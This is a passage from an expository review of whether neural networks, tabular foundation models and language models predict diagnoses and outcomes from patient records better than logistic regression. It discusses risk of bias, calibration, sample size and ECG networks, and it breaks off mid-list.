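Most papers contained several comparisons, 282 in all that gave usable AUCs. For each one, the reviewers asked whether any of five things might have tilted it:

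- The validation was biased or unclear, for example because the test patients had played a part in building the model.
- The researchers let the data choose the characteristics before fitting one model but not before fitting the other.
- They treated continuous measurements differently, for example by cutting age into categories for the regression only.
- They gave the two models different characteristics.
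- They corrected for the rarity of the disease in only one of the models.

A comparison counted as low-risk only if the answer to all five questions was a clear "no". The most common problem was validation, which was biased or unclear for at least one model in 48 of the 71 studies. Biased validation usually favours the more flexible method. A network has many settings to choose, such as the number of hidden units and the size of the penalty on large weights, whereas a plain regression has almost none. If researchers try 50 settings and report the best result on the same patients, part of that result is luck, which inflates the network's score but not the regression's.

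In *A machine learning model to predict the risk of 30-day readmissions*, a study of heart failure patients, boosted trees had the highest AUC of all the methods while the researchers were choosing settings, but the lowest in the final ten-fold cross-validation.

The reviewers pooled the differences on a logit scale, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), because an AUC cannot exceed 1 and an increase from 0.95 to 0.97 is harder to achieve than one from 0.70 to 0.72. The last column below gives their results converted back to AUC, for a regression with an AUC of 0.75.

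| Comparisons | Advantage of machine learning in logit(AUC), with 95% interval | Matching AUC if regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| All 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |
| 137 at high risk of bias | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| 145 at low risk of bias | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |

Bias may not explain the whole gap, because studies that describe their methods poorly may also differ from the others in size or subject. But there is a clear mechanism by which bias would produce such a gap, and no comparable reason for machine learning to actually work better in badly described studies.

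The average of 0.00 includes single decision trees, which did worse than every other kind of machine learning. The other methods did about equally well, so without the trees the average would be somewhat above zero. However, most of the regressions were crude, which may have raised the average. Only seven of the 71 studies looked for curved relationships, and 63 did not mention interactions. A comparison with such a regression could still count as low-risk, because the five items do not cover the quality of the regression. How far these two effects cancel out is unknown.

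In the review's 23 comparisons with more than 100 characteristics, the median difference in AUC was −0.005, very slightly in favour of regression. All 23 were at high risk of bias, which on average was associated with better results for machine learning. The comparisons came from seven studies, so the evidence is thin, but it doesn't support the claim, often made by advocates of machine learning, that it does better with hundreds of characteristics, more than a statistician could sort through by hand.

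### Google's hospital records

The review covers mainly small networks on small datasets. Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues at Google tested whether a large network with far more data would do better, using 216,221 hospital stays at two American university hospitals (*Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, 2018). Three of their four tasks were prognostic: predicting death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days, and a stay of at least seven days.

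Their networks received the entire record up to the time of prediction. Each medication name, laboratory value or word in a doctor's note counted as one piece of data, and an average record held 216,744 pieces by discharge. The researchers trained three kinds of network for each task, combined their predictions, and tested the result on a random tenth of the patients, held out until the end. They treated the two hospitals separately, so each AUC is for patients from the same hospital as the training data.

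The comparison models were logistic regressions based on published scores. The one that predicted death used four vital signs and 24 common laboratory tests.

| Outcome and time of prediction | Networks, hospitals A and B | Small regression, hospitals A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, 24 hours after admission | 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.85 and 0.86 |
| Readmission, at discharge | 0.77 and 0.76 | 0.70 and 0.68 |
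| Stay of seven days or more, 24 hours after admission | 0.86 and 0.85 | 0.76 and 0.74 |

These are large differences. To catch 80% of the deaths at hospital A, doctors would have to check 7.4 flagged patients for each death using the networks, and 14.3 using the regression. *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Rajkomar and Oren, 2018), posted on Google's blog the day the paper came out, presented the results as a gain over "traditional" methods, with 0.86 for long stays against 0.76 for "traditional logistic regression".

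But the networks had tens of thousands of possible predictors, while the regression for death had 28. This difference is the fourth item on Christodoulou and colleagues' list. The table shows that a network with the whole record beats a regression with a small part of it, but not how much of the gain comes from the network and how much from the extra data.

The Google researchers ran the fairer test but reported it in the paper's supplement. Slides by Tangchitnob (2023), in *Journal Club*, describe two regressions that used all the available variables. One ignored the order of events, and the other sorted them into five periods, from the last day to more than a year ago. Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique*, summarize the result by saying that a regression on simple counts came "very close to or within the margin of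 error" of the combined networks on all three outcomes. Nigam Shah co-authored both their paper and the Google paper, so their summary is unlikely to be biased against it. Suttaket, Vardhan and Kok (2024), in *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression*, cite the same supplementary table as evidence that regression often performs as well as deep learning (networks with many layers).

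So most of the ten-point gap in predicting death at hospital A came from the additional data. The networks may have kept a small advantage, since "very close" results can still differ.

To run a regression on a patient's whole hospital record, researchers usually give each diagnosis, drug, procedure and test its own column and count how often it occurs. Steinberg and colleagues obtained 21,664 such columns from the records of Stanford's hospitals. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting, and nobody has to select variables by hand. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that the novelty of the Google paper lies less in the gain in accuracy than in avoiding this selection, but a penalized regression on counts avoids it as well.

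Counting events discards their order, so a patient whose kidney values are getting worse can look the same as one whose values are recovering. Suttaket and colleagues extended logistic regression to learn patterns over time, and report that their model predicted better than leading networks on four medical tasks. If so, the order carries some useful information and a network is not the best way to use it. However, they were testing their own model, and Christodoulou and colleagues excluded papers that did this.

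Google's fourth task, which was closer to diagnosis, was to list all the diagnoses that the hospital would record for a patient, out of 14,025 possible codes. At discharge, the networks reached an average AUC of 0.90, with each code weighted by its frequency. Rajkomar and colleagues did not compare this with a regression because they knew of no commonly used model for the task. This figure does not measure diagnostic skill. Rajkomar and Oren write that the model "is not diagnosing patients" and compare it to a good listener. In their example, a doctor prescribes two particular antibiotics to a patient with fever and cough, and the model can infer from this that the doctor is treating pneumonia.

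### Studies in which the network won

Some studies report that neural networks clearly beat the other methods on the same patients and apparently the same data. One such study of diagnosis, *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool*, used hospital records to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. A random forest reached an AUC of 0.91 and beat logistic regression, and a neural network beat both. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000. The network's predicted risks were also better calibrated overall, although they varied more from one part of the cross-validation to another. The difference is probably real for these patients, but the p-value doesn't measure its size, and cross-validation within one set of records can't show whether it would hold elsewhere.

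The largest gap is in a prognostic study, *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt*. The researchers tested their models on patients they followed forward in time, which is a harder test than a random split. The neural network had an AUC of 0.769, compared with 0.702 for boosted trees and 0.604 for a penalized logistic regression.

The trees also beat the regression by ten points, which suggests that suicide risk depends on combinations of characteristics that a plain regression misses. Alternatively, the regression may have been poorly built. The network's lead over the trees is less certain, with a p-value of 0.05 and overlapping confidence intervals (0.721 to 0.817 for the network and 0.652 to 0.751 for the trees).

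Results for the same disease can differ a good deal between studies. In the heart failure study mentioned above, a neural network had the best AUC, at 0.705. The same paper describes two earlier comparisons of neural networks with regression for predicting readmission after heart failure. The network led by 0.022 in one (0.676 against 0.654), and the two models differed by only 0.005 in the other.

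Networks have a weaker record against boosted trees and random forests than against regression. Steinberg and colleagues cite a comparison by Chen and colleagues in which both tree methods consistently outperformed neural networks on a range of clinical outcomes. They also note that papers proposing a new network design generally report gains over the methods they compare it with, whereas comparisons with simple but well-built models have found little or no advantage. The 2019 review suggests that networks beat single decision trees, as do almost all other methods.

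### Good ranking, wrong risks

All the AUCs above measure ranking. Christodoulou and colleagues found that 56 of their 71 studies did not address calibration, and that only one assessed clinical usefulness with net benefit. The studies that do report calibration sometimes show disappointing results.

Avati and colleagues at Stanford built a deep network that predicted which patients would die within a year, to find those who might benefit from palliative care. It used 13,654 features from the hospital record and had an AUC of 0.93. *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?*, a critique on a statistician's blog, points out that patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk below 10% in the paper's calibration plot, although Avati and colleagues had called the network "reasonably calibrated".

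The critique contrasts this with the Intermountain Risk Score, a set of logistic regressions that use age, sex and routine blood tests. The score had an AUC of 0.87 for death within 30 days, even though its developers had grouped every blood value into fifths, which discards information. This shows how well a few blood tests can predict death, but it is not a fair comparison with the network because the two models predicted death over different periods in different patients. The critique also claims that the network's worse calibration more than cancels out its better ranking. This claim has no good basis because, as the critique concedes, the score's developers did not publish a detailed calibration plot.

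A 2023 comparison of models for breast cancer prognosis found a similar weakness. A neural network ranked patients well but was badly calibrated for those with advanced-stage disease. Calibration averaged over all patients can look good even when the risks for one group are wrong, and treatment decisions in advanced disease depend heavily on the risk estimate. Recalibrating the whole model may not fix the problem. If the risks are too high in one stage and about right in the others, a single correction for everyone will make the accurate estimates worse.

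### Why flexibility pays so little

Why does the ability to represent curves and interactions make so little difference on patient records?

Part of the reason is that doctors and laboratories have already constructed many of the useful features in patient records, such as the ECG readings in the chest pain studies. Suttaket and colleagues give the example of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar and that years of research have established as a marker of diabetes. A network has to construct such features itself when it works from an image. When they are already in the record, a simple weighted sum of them often predicts nearly as well as any model can.

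The second reason is weak signal. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that machine learning works well when the signal is strong relative to the noise, as in handwriting recognition, and that clinical prediction often has a poor signal-to-noise ratio. A handwritten "7" is almost always recognizable, but two patients with identical records may well have different outcomes because the records leave out most of what determines those outcomes.

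This limits how accurate any method can be. Suppose that half of a group of patients have a true risk of 10%, given everything in their records, and the other half have a true risk of 30%. The high-risk half will include 75% of the patients who turn out to be ill and 44% of those who turn out to be healthy. A perfect model, which gives each patient their true risk, would therefore have an AUC of 0.66, and no network can do better without new measurements. If a regression already scores 0.65 in such a group, a network could barely improve on it.

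*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* trained networks on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only demographic data, information available at admission and the charges from the first day. The charges show what the staff ordered but not what the tests found. The networks still had AUCs of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission, not very far below Google's figures for the entire record. Much of the signal in a hospital record thus seems to come from the doctors' own judgement about what to order. This is a problem for diagnosis, because a model that relies on a doctor's suspicion is of little help before the doctor suspects anything.

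The third reason is that flexible models need more data. Christodoulou and colleagues argue that machine learning needs more patients than regression does, citing a 2014 simulation study by van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg whose title calls modern modelling techniques "data hungry". This goes against the common belief that machine learning is better at handling many characteristics.

Suppose a typical study has 1,250 patients and 19 characteristics. At the review's median disease rate of 18%, 225 of the patients have the disease. A logistic regression has 20 weights to estimate, or about 11 cases per weight, while a network with five hidden units has 106, or about two cases per weight. If two of the characteristics interact and each is present in one patient in ten, independently of the other, only 12 or 13 patients will have both. Raising their risk from 15% to 30% would increase the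 expected number of cases among them from about two to about four, a difference that often arises by chance. The 19 characteristics form 171 pairs, so some pairs will show a convincing interaction by luck alone. The network can represent the true interaction but cannot distinguish it from the false ones.

Large hospital databases help less than their size suggests, because the number of patients with the disease matters more than the total. Steinberg and colleagues had 3.4 million patient records, but for one task, predicting which people without known diabetes would have an HbA1c in the diabetic range, they had 83,550 test results, of which 1,651 were abnormal. This shortage of cases is why some researchers now pretrain networks on other patients.

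Lack of data may not be the main obstacle in every case. Google's training set contained almost 4,500 deaths, far more than a typical study has, yet a regression with the same inputs performed nearly as well as the networks. The published comparisons don't settle whether 4,500 cases are too few for records with tens of thousands of possible predictors or whether the records contain few strong interactions to find.

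### How small a difference could these studies detect?

Most studies are too small to show whether networks and regression perform equally well on patient records. If the researchers in the typical study set aside 30% of their 1,250 patients for testing, they would have 375 test patients, 68 of them ill. An observed AUC of 0.75 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.82.

Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise than comparing them on different patients, because a patient who is hard to classify is usually hard for both models. But even if the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.045. If the network's true AUC were higher by 0.02, the study would usually find no significant difference.

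In a 2026 study of patients with subdural haematoma, a bleed between the brain and its outer covering, the AUCs of the competing models lay within 0.015 of one another. The smallest difference the study could reliably have detected was about 0.031. The models may be equally good, but the study would often have given a similar result if one of them was better by 0.02.

The pooled result of the 2019 review has the same limitation, in a milder form. Where regression scores 0.75, the interval for the low-risk comparisons is compatible with machine learning scoring anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78. The review therefore supports the claim that nobody has shown a general advantage for machine learning on patient records, but it does not rule out a modest one. It is even weaker evidence about any particular disease because it averages over many, so a real gain for peripheral artery disease would be compatible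 with an average of zero.

To show that two models are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then test enough patients for the whole confidence interval to fit within that margin. Under the same assumptions as above, an interval of 0.01 either side of zero would take about 3,800 test patients, around 680 of them with the disease. That is three times as many patients as the median study in the review had for training and testing together.

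## Have networks pretrained on large datasets changed the answer?

Most of the networks described so far learned only from the patients in their own study, and these studies usually have too few cases for a flexible model. Pretraining is meant to get round this shortage. Researchers first train a network on a large body of other data, which may be simulated tables, other patients' records or general text, and then apply it to the small clinical dataset.

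### Learning from simulated tables

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that is pretrained on many tables and can then make predictions for a new table without any fitting. The best known is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. TabICL and Mitra work similarly.

TabPFN has learned from simulated data. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on version 3, a program generates each table in four main steps:

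1. It draws the size of the table at random, for example 600 rows and 12 columns.
2. It draws a random diagram of causes, in which arrows show which quantities influence which others.
3. For each row, it gives random values to the quantities that have no causes. It then follows the arrows and computes every other quantity from its causes, using randomly chosen formulas and some noise.
4. It picks some quantities as columns and one as the outcome. The rest stay hidden, like the many causes of disease that no hospital records.

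The computer then hides the outcome in some of the rows, and the network has to predict it from the complete rows. If D stands for the complete rows, x for the characteristics of a row with a hidden outcome, and y for its true outcome, training minimises the average of

−ln q(y | x, D)

where q is the probability that the network gave to the true outcome. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The lowest possible average belongs to a network that considers every process that could have produced D and weights each by how plausible it is given the data. Statisticians call this Bayesian inference, and after millions of tables the network approximates it.

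At a hospital, D is the table of past patients with known diagnoses and x is the new patient. Both go into the network together, much as someone might give a chatbot worked examples along with a question. The prediction comes out in a single pass, and none of the network's weights change. TabPFN-3 compresses each patient's row into a list of numbers, compares the new patient's list with those of the past patients, and gives each past patient a weight according to similarity. The predicted risk is essentially the weighted share of past patients who had the disease:

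p = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ

The weights a add up to 1, and y is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. If three past patients had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third were ill, the predicted risk would be 70%. Older methods also predict from similar patients, but they need somebody to define "similar", while here the definition comes from pretraining.

This could help with small datasets because the network does not have to estimate any weights from the hospital's patients. Its weights already reflect how often a strong pattern in a small simulated table arose by chance. Whether that carries over to medicine depends on how closely the simulated tables resemble medical ones.

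Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 won more than 80% of its comparisons with tuned boosted trees on TabArena, a collection of 51 datasets from many fields. But the company was testing its own product, and a win rate does not show how large the wins were.

### Ninety-four biomedical datasets

*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest biomedical test. It compared 23 models on 94 public datasets, trying up to 100 settings for nearly every model. The datasets cover gene activity and drug properties as well as hospital records, so many have nothing to do with diagnosis. At least one foundation model was among the five best models on 88 datasets. At least one tree-based model was in the top five on 57 datasets, at least one neural network trained from scratch on 48, and at least one classical method, such as penalized regression, on 41.

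The 88 is less impressive than it sounds, because five of the 21 models in the main ranking were foundation models. If all 21 were equally good, at least one foundation model would reach the top five on about 74 datasets. The classical methods did much worse than chance. The ranking included seven of them, so at least one would reach the top five on about 85 datasets by chance.

| Model | Average place among 21 models |
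|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model, best average) | 8.0 |
| TabPFN-2.5 (foundation model) | 8.2 |
| TabM (neural network trained from scratch) | 8.2 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 9.1 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 10.0 |
| Penalized regressions (three versions) | 10.9 to 11.4 |
| Plain regression | 15.2 |
| Single decision tree | 18.8 |

The best model ranked only eighth on average, so the winner changed from one dataset to the next. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the ten best-ranked models, which included both kinds of boosted trees in the table. Any general advantage among the ten must therefore be modest, though this does not show that they are equally good. Adding a penalty to a plain regression moved it up about four places, and switching from there to the best foundation model gained less. This fits the earlier evidence that many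 networks won because they were compared with a crude regression.

Classical methods came closer to the foundation models on datasets with many characteristics per patient, such as gene activity studies with thousands of measurements on perhaps a few hundred people.

Some of the researchers had built one of the five foundation models in the main ranking, though it came seventh. The newest TabPFN version tested was 2.5. Prior Labs released version 3 in May 2026 and version 3.5 in September, so the result may understate what current models can do.

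Two studies that used only clinical data suggest that dataset size matters. One of them, *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2025), included a task close to diagnosis, predicting the diagnosis an emergency department would record at discharge. TabPFN and TabICL had the best average ranks across all the emergency data, but boosted trees led consistently on the intensive care data, where the tasks were prognostic.

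*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN and related models ranked well on 12 small and medium-sized clinical datasets but fell behind boosted trees on two large intensive-care databases. The study used TabPFN version 2, which Prior Labs had validated only up to 10,000 rows. Part of the decline may therefore come from that version's limits, since TabPFN-3 can handle a million rows with up to 200 columns.

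It is also unclear how much of a large network these tables need. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the main layers in each of eight foundation models with a single linear step. The typical loss in AUC across 163 general datasets was at most 0.002. When they kept only one of TabPFN-3's main layers, its AUC on a set of intensive-care records fell by 0.009. This fits the earlier explanation that patient tables contain few complicated patterns.

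### Checking predictions against the true risk

All these comparisons mainly measure how well models rank or classify patients. Calibration is harder to judge because real patients either have the disease or don't, and their true risk is unknown. Ebrahim avoided this problem by simulating patients, and published the rules for declaring one model better than another before running the main simulation in October 2026. The simulation compared TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 with the penalized logistic regression described earlier. The main part had 48 scenarios, with 200 to 3,000 patients, disease rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and four shapes of relationship between patient characteristics and risk.

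The main measure was the average gap between a predicted risk and the true risk of the patients who received that prediction. TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to the regression in 44 scenarios and better in four, all with 200 patients and a disease rate of 3%, or about six cases each. Mitra-v2 was equivalent in 44 and better in two, and the results in the other two were inconclusive. TabICLv2 was better in the same four scenarios as TabPFN-3.5, equivalent in 40, and worse in the four with 3,000 patients and a 3% disease rate.

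The criterion for "equivalent" was loose. In 12 of the 48 scenarios, even the true risks counted only as equivalent to the regression's predictions. TabPFN-3.5 also showed signs of a benefit in small samples that the main measure did not capture. With 200 patients and a disease rate of 10%, the regression exaggerated the differences between patients, as described earlier. At the same disease rate, TabPFN-3.5's predictions were about right or slightly too cautious, with calibration slopes of 1.02 to 1.19 in samples of 200 and 500 patients.

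TabICLv2 probably did poorly because its developers set it to divide every log-odds by 0.9, which makes predictions more extreme. For example, a risk of 4.7% (log-odds −3) becomes 3.4% (log-odds −3.3). When a disease is rare, almost every patient has a negative log-odds, so the division lowers the average predicted risk. With 3,000 patients and a true rate of 3%, TabICLv2 predicted about 2.3% to 2.4% on average. In a test at a disease rate of 10%, removing the division largely solved the problem.

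The 48 scenarios may understate the benefit of pretraining, because each had only eight characteristics per patient. Ebrahim also drew 1,000 scenarios at random, with 4 to 30 characteristics and 150 to 4,000 patients. The foundation models were better than the regression by more than one percentage point in 25% to 38% of these, and never worse by that much. The gains came mostly in small datasets with many characteristics. This seems to conflict with TabBioMed, where classical methods did relatively well when there were many characteristics per patient. The results may differ because Ebrahim's regressions had a fixed, mild penalty, while those in TabBioMed had penalties tuned to each dataset, and some of the datasets had thousands of characteristics.

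Even with 3,000 patients, a hospital that trains any of these models once runs a considerable risk of getting a poorly calibrated one. Ebrahim called a model roughly calibrated if its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the truth (0.3 points when the disease rate was 3%) and its calibration intercept and slope were within 0.1 of their ideal values. At disease rates of 10% and 30%, between 63% and 83% of the simulated samples produced a roughly calibrated model with the regression, TabPFN-3.5 or Mitra-v2. At 3%, only 35% to 50% did.

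Recalibration on local patients, which replaces each log-odds with a + b × log-odds, can help. When the foundation models and the regression were both recalibrated on 500 local patients, they were equivalent in nearly every scenario. Ebrahim also tested the models on real stroke patients, predicting death or dependency, which is prognosis rather than diagnosis. The outcome rate differed between the training and test populations (80% against 55%), and the average gap was 20 to 22 percentage points. Recalibration cut it to about 2.

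Recalibration can also do harm, because estimates of a and b from only 100 local patients are unreliable. In one scenario, recalibrating on 100 patients raised TabPFN-3.5's average gap from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Even recalibrating on 500 patients made results slightly worse when the original model had been trained on 3,000 patients from the same population.

### Learning from other patients' records

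Another approach is to pretrain on the records of real patients, who need not have the disease in question. A hospital record is a sequence of events, each with a time, a code for what happened and sometimes a value, such as "day 3, creatinine test, 140". Researchers can train a network to predict the next event from all the earlier ones, much as language models are trained to predict the next word. This needs no diagnoses from specialists. The training set from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database, contains about 2,000 events per patient, each of which the network can be trained to predict.

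Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Loss to Rule Them All* that predicting only the next event's code follows language modeling too closely. The code doesn't include when the event happens or what the test shows, and both matter in medicine. An earlier network, MOTOR, predicts how long it will be until each code next appears. Their network, ORA, predicts the time and the value together. For each code, it assigns probabilities to a grid of time periods and value ranges. If the next creatinine test comes after five days and is high, training raises the probability in the matching cell. If no further test appears before the record ends, training lowers the probability that one would have occurred by then.

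After pretraining, the network converts a patient's history into a list of several hundred numbers. The researchers then fit a logistic regression to these numbers to predict a given disease. The final model is still a regression, but a network has constructed its inputs, as networks do for images.

Jing and colleagues tested ORA on seven yes/no tasks, including heart attack, stroke, coeliac disease and death in hospital. It had a higher average AUC than its competitors, which included boosted trees and several other pretrained networks, on both datasets: 0.800 on MIMIC-IV and 0.834 on records from Columbia University's medical centre. The researchers also trained the same network with each type of prediction target, and ORA's target generally did best. This is good evidence that the choice of target matters, though they were testing their own design.

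Pretrained networks had a larger lead in cancer. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, Park, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict eight cancers from records that stopped three years before diagnosis. Strictly speaking, this is risk prediction rather than diagnosis, although an undetected tumour may already be causing symptoms. They compared boosted trees with MOTOR and with CEHR-GPT, a network pretrained on event sequences. The table gives the AUCs.

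| Cancer | Boosted trees | CEHR-GPT | MOTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.866 | 0.883 | 0.901 |
| Prostate | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Colorectal | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.878 |
| Lung | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Ovarian | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Pancreatic | 0.732 | 0.796 | 0.845 |
| Liver | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.933 |
| Stomach | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.798 |

MOTOR led for every cancer, but it also received laboratory results and other observations that the trees did not. The same flaw made Google's networks look so far ahead of regression. CEHR-GPT is the fairer comparison, because it used the same kinds of data as the trees. It led for seven of the eight cancers, by 0.035 on average across all eight. The confidence intervals overlap for every cancer, so any single lead could be due to chance, but seven out of eight is unlikely to be chance alone. The largest gains were for stomach and pancreatic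 cancer, where the trees did worst. These cancers are relatively uncommon, and pretraining should help most when there are few cases to learn from.

Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) came to a less favourable conclusion in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*. They tested eight tasks using EHRSHOT, a public set of patient records made for comparing such methods. Three tasks were to predict hospital use, such as a long stay, and five were to predict the first diagnosis of a disease, such as lupus or pancreatic cancer, within a year of a hospital visit.

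Their simple method counted each patient's diagnoses and drugs in 388 broad categories, once for the past year and once for the time before, and either boosted trees or TabPFN made the prediction from the counts. They compared it with CLMBR, a network that Steinberg and colleagues had pretrained on event sequences, and with a system in which a language model summarizes the record and a second network makes a prediction from the summary. When the researchers used each patient's earliest eligible visit, the counting method had the best AUC on five tasks, the summary system on three and CLMBR on none. On the seven tasks they could use with the latest visit, the counting method was best on four, the summary system on two and CLMBR on one.

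Counting did only slightly better than the summaries, and its lead is not entirely due to older methods, because Gao and colleagues reported whichever of boosted trees and TabPFN did better. Still, CLMBR's pretraining gave no general advantage over well-chosen counts.

Pretraining may have helped in one study and not in the other partly because the competing models were given different features. Park and colleagues gave their trees about 27,000 separate features in the basic version of the model, whereas Gao and colleagues grouped related codes, which leaves fewer nearly empty columns. CLMBR is also older than MOTOR.

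A third comparison had a result between these two. *GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested predictions of death in hospital, long stays and readmission in MIMIC-IV. Boosted trees on code counts had an average AUC of 0.864, and EHR-BERT, a pretrained network, had 0.871. The network's lead was small but consistent across the three tasks.

### Language models as risk predictors

General language models have learned from text rather than tables or patient records. A user can write out a patient's findings and ask for a risk without supplying data on past patients. This task differs from naming a diagnosis from a written case description because the answer must be a probability and the patients are ordinary ones from hospital databases.

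*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 language models data from the first 24 hours of intensive care, along with coded diagnoses and procedures. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 from Anthropic, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-405B. The study compared them with six conventional methods, including logistic regression and boosted trees, trained on 6,600 patients without tuning. The table shows the AUC of the best model of each type for four of the seven outcomes.

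| Outcome | Best conventional model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 0.823 | 0.689 |
| Stay of more than 14 days | 0.855 | 0.712 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.733 | 0.523 |

The language models came closest when predicting death, where general medical knowledge about severe illness helps a lot. They were barely better than chance at predicting readmission, which may depend more on local practice and on patterns textbooks do not describe. For sepsis, the outcome closest to diagnosis, the gap was 13 points.

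A small diagnostic comparison gives a similar result. *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reports that a GPT model working from written descriptions was right about coronary artery disease in 66.7% of patients, compared with 84.1% for logistic regression and 92.3% for boosted trees. The GPT model detected 93.3% of the patients with the disease but wrongly flagged about 60% of those without it. Its percentages are consistent with a test on as few as 30 patients, half of them ill. An accuracy of 84.1% is not possible with 30 patients, so the methods were probably not tested on the same group.

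Asking a model to reason step by step did not help in Shin and Kim's study. Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.827 for predicting death in hospital when it answered directly and 0.678 when it reasoned first. Boosted trees had an AUC of 0.953.

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The most recent in these comparisons is GPT-5.6-Sol. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) asked it to predict how long patients with five types of cancer would live, which is prognosis rather than diagnosis. They compared it with random survival forests, a version of the random forest for survival times, trained on patients from the same databases.

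GPT-5.6-Sol's estimates of survival time were often nearly as good as the forest's. For lung cancer in one of the two databases, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the forest. For prostate cancer in the same database, its average error was smaller, at 5.52 years compared with 6.58. But it was worse than the forest at ranking patients for every cancer in both databases. Among those prostate patients, it put about 75% of pairs in the right order, compared with 82% for the forest. This can happen when a model's estimates reflect how long people with a given cancer usually live but are less accurate about which of two similar patients is worse off.

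Further training on patient data narrows or closes the gap. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), researchers trained an open language model, gpt-oss-120B, on hospital notes, using later notes to check predictions made from earlier ones. The model improved substantially and slightly outperformed GPT-5, which had no such training.

Shin and Kim connected a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to a network pretrained on event sequences. Prompted with the written-out record, the language model alone had an average AUC of 0.646 on their three outcomes. The combined system, trained separately for each outcome, reached 0.879, compared with 0.864 for boosted trees. A version that had to list its evidence before answering scored 0.866, about the same as the trees. Reliable lists would be useful to a doctor, but an automatic word comparison found no match in the patient's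 record for 44% of the findings listed.

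## Where do neural networks clearly win?

Neural networks gain little on patient records partly because doctors and laboratories have already turned raw observations into useful variables. Images and waveforms come without such variables, so a model must first find the useful shapes, which networks with many layers can learn to do from examples. The ECG is the best place to measure the benefit of this because cardiologists have written rules for reading it, manufacturers have built those rules into software, and an angiogram (an X-ray film of the heart's arteries taken with dye) can later show which patients had a blocked artery.

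### How a network finds shapes

A doctor can't read an X-ray whose pixels have been shuffled, because shuffling destroys the shapes that neighbouring pixels form. A regression on a table of blood results is unaffected by shuffling the columns, provided they are shuffled in the same way for every patient.

A convolutional layer looks for such shapes wherever they occur. Each of its units, called a filter, takes a weighted sum of a short stretch of the signal, then slides along and does the same to the next stretch with the same weights. For a filter with k weights, the output at position t is

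zₜ = f(b + w₁xₜ + w₂xₜ₊₁ + … + wₖxₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

With f and b left out for simplicity, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 turns the voltages 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 into 0, 2, 2, 0, −2. The output is positive where the voltage rises and negative where it falls. If the same step came ten samples later, so would the output. Back-propagation sets the weights, as in any other network.

Sharing weights along the signal also reduces the number of weights needed. *ECG-SMART-NET* (Riek, Akcakaya and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that detects a blocked coronary artery from one representative heartbeat, with 400 voltages from each of the 12 leads. Its first layer has 64 filters of seven weights each, or 448 weights. Connecting 64 ordinary hidden units to all 4,800 voltages would require 307,200 weights.

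Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, and the network gradually shortens the signal from 400 steps to 13. A filter three steps wide therefore covers more and more of the heartbeat, and can respond to a whole shape rather than a single slope. The 12 leads stay separate until a last set of filters combines them. Combining them matters because a blocked artery often raises the trace in some leads and lowers it in leads that face the opposite way. The network then averages over time, which leaves 512 numbers per patient, and converts a weighted sum of these into a probability. This last step is essentially a logistic regression on features the network has learned.

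Transformer layers, the other common design, cut an image into small patches and turn each into a list of numbers. They update each patch's list with a weighted average of all the others, much as TabPFN weights past patients by their similarity to a new one. This lets a single layer relate two distant parts of an image. However, a transformer usually needs more training images, because it has to learn that neighbouring pixels are related.

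### How ECG software applies written rules

Conventional software works from measurements. Al-Zaiti, Martin-Gill and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction*, describe the steps in a program made by Philips:

1. It removes noise and slow drift, discards abnormal beats, and takes the median of the remaining beats in each lead.
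2. It combines the leads into one signal and finds where each wave starts, peaks and ends. The main ones are the QRS complex (the tall spike as the heart contracts) and the T wave (the hump as it recovers).
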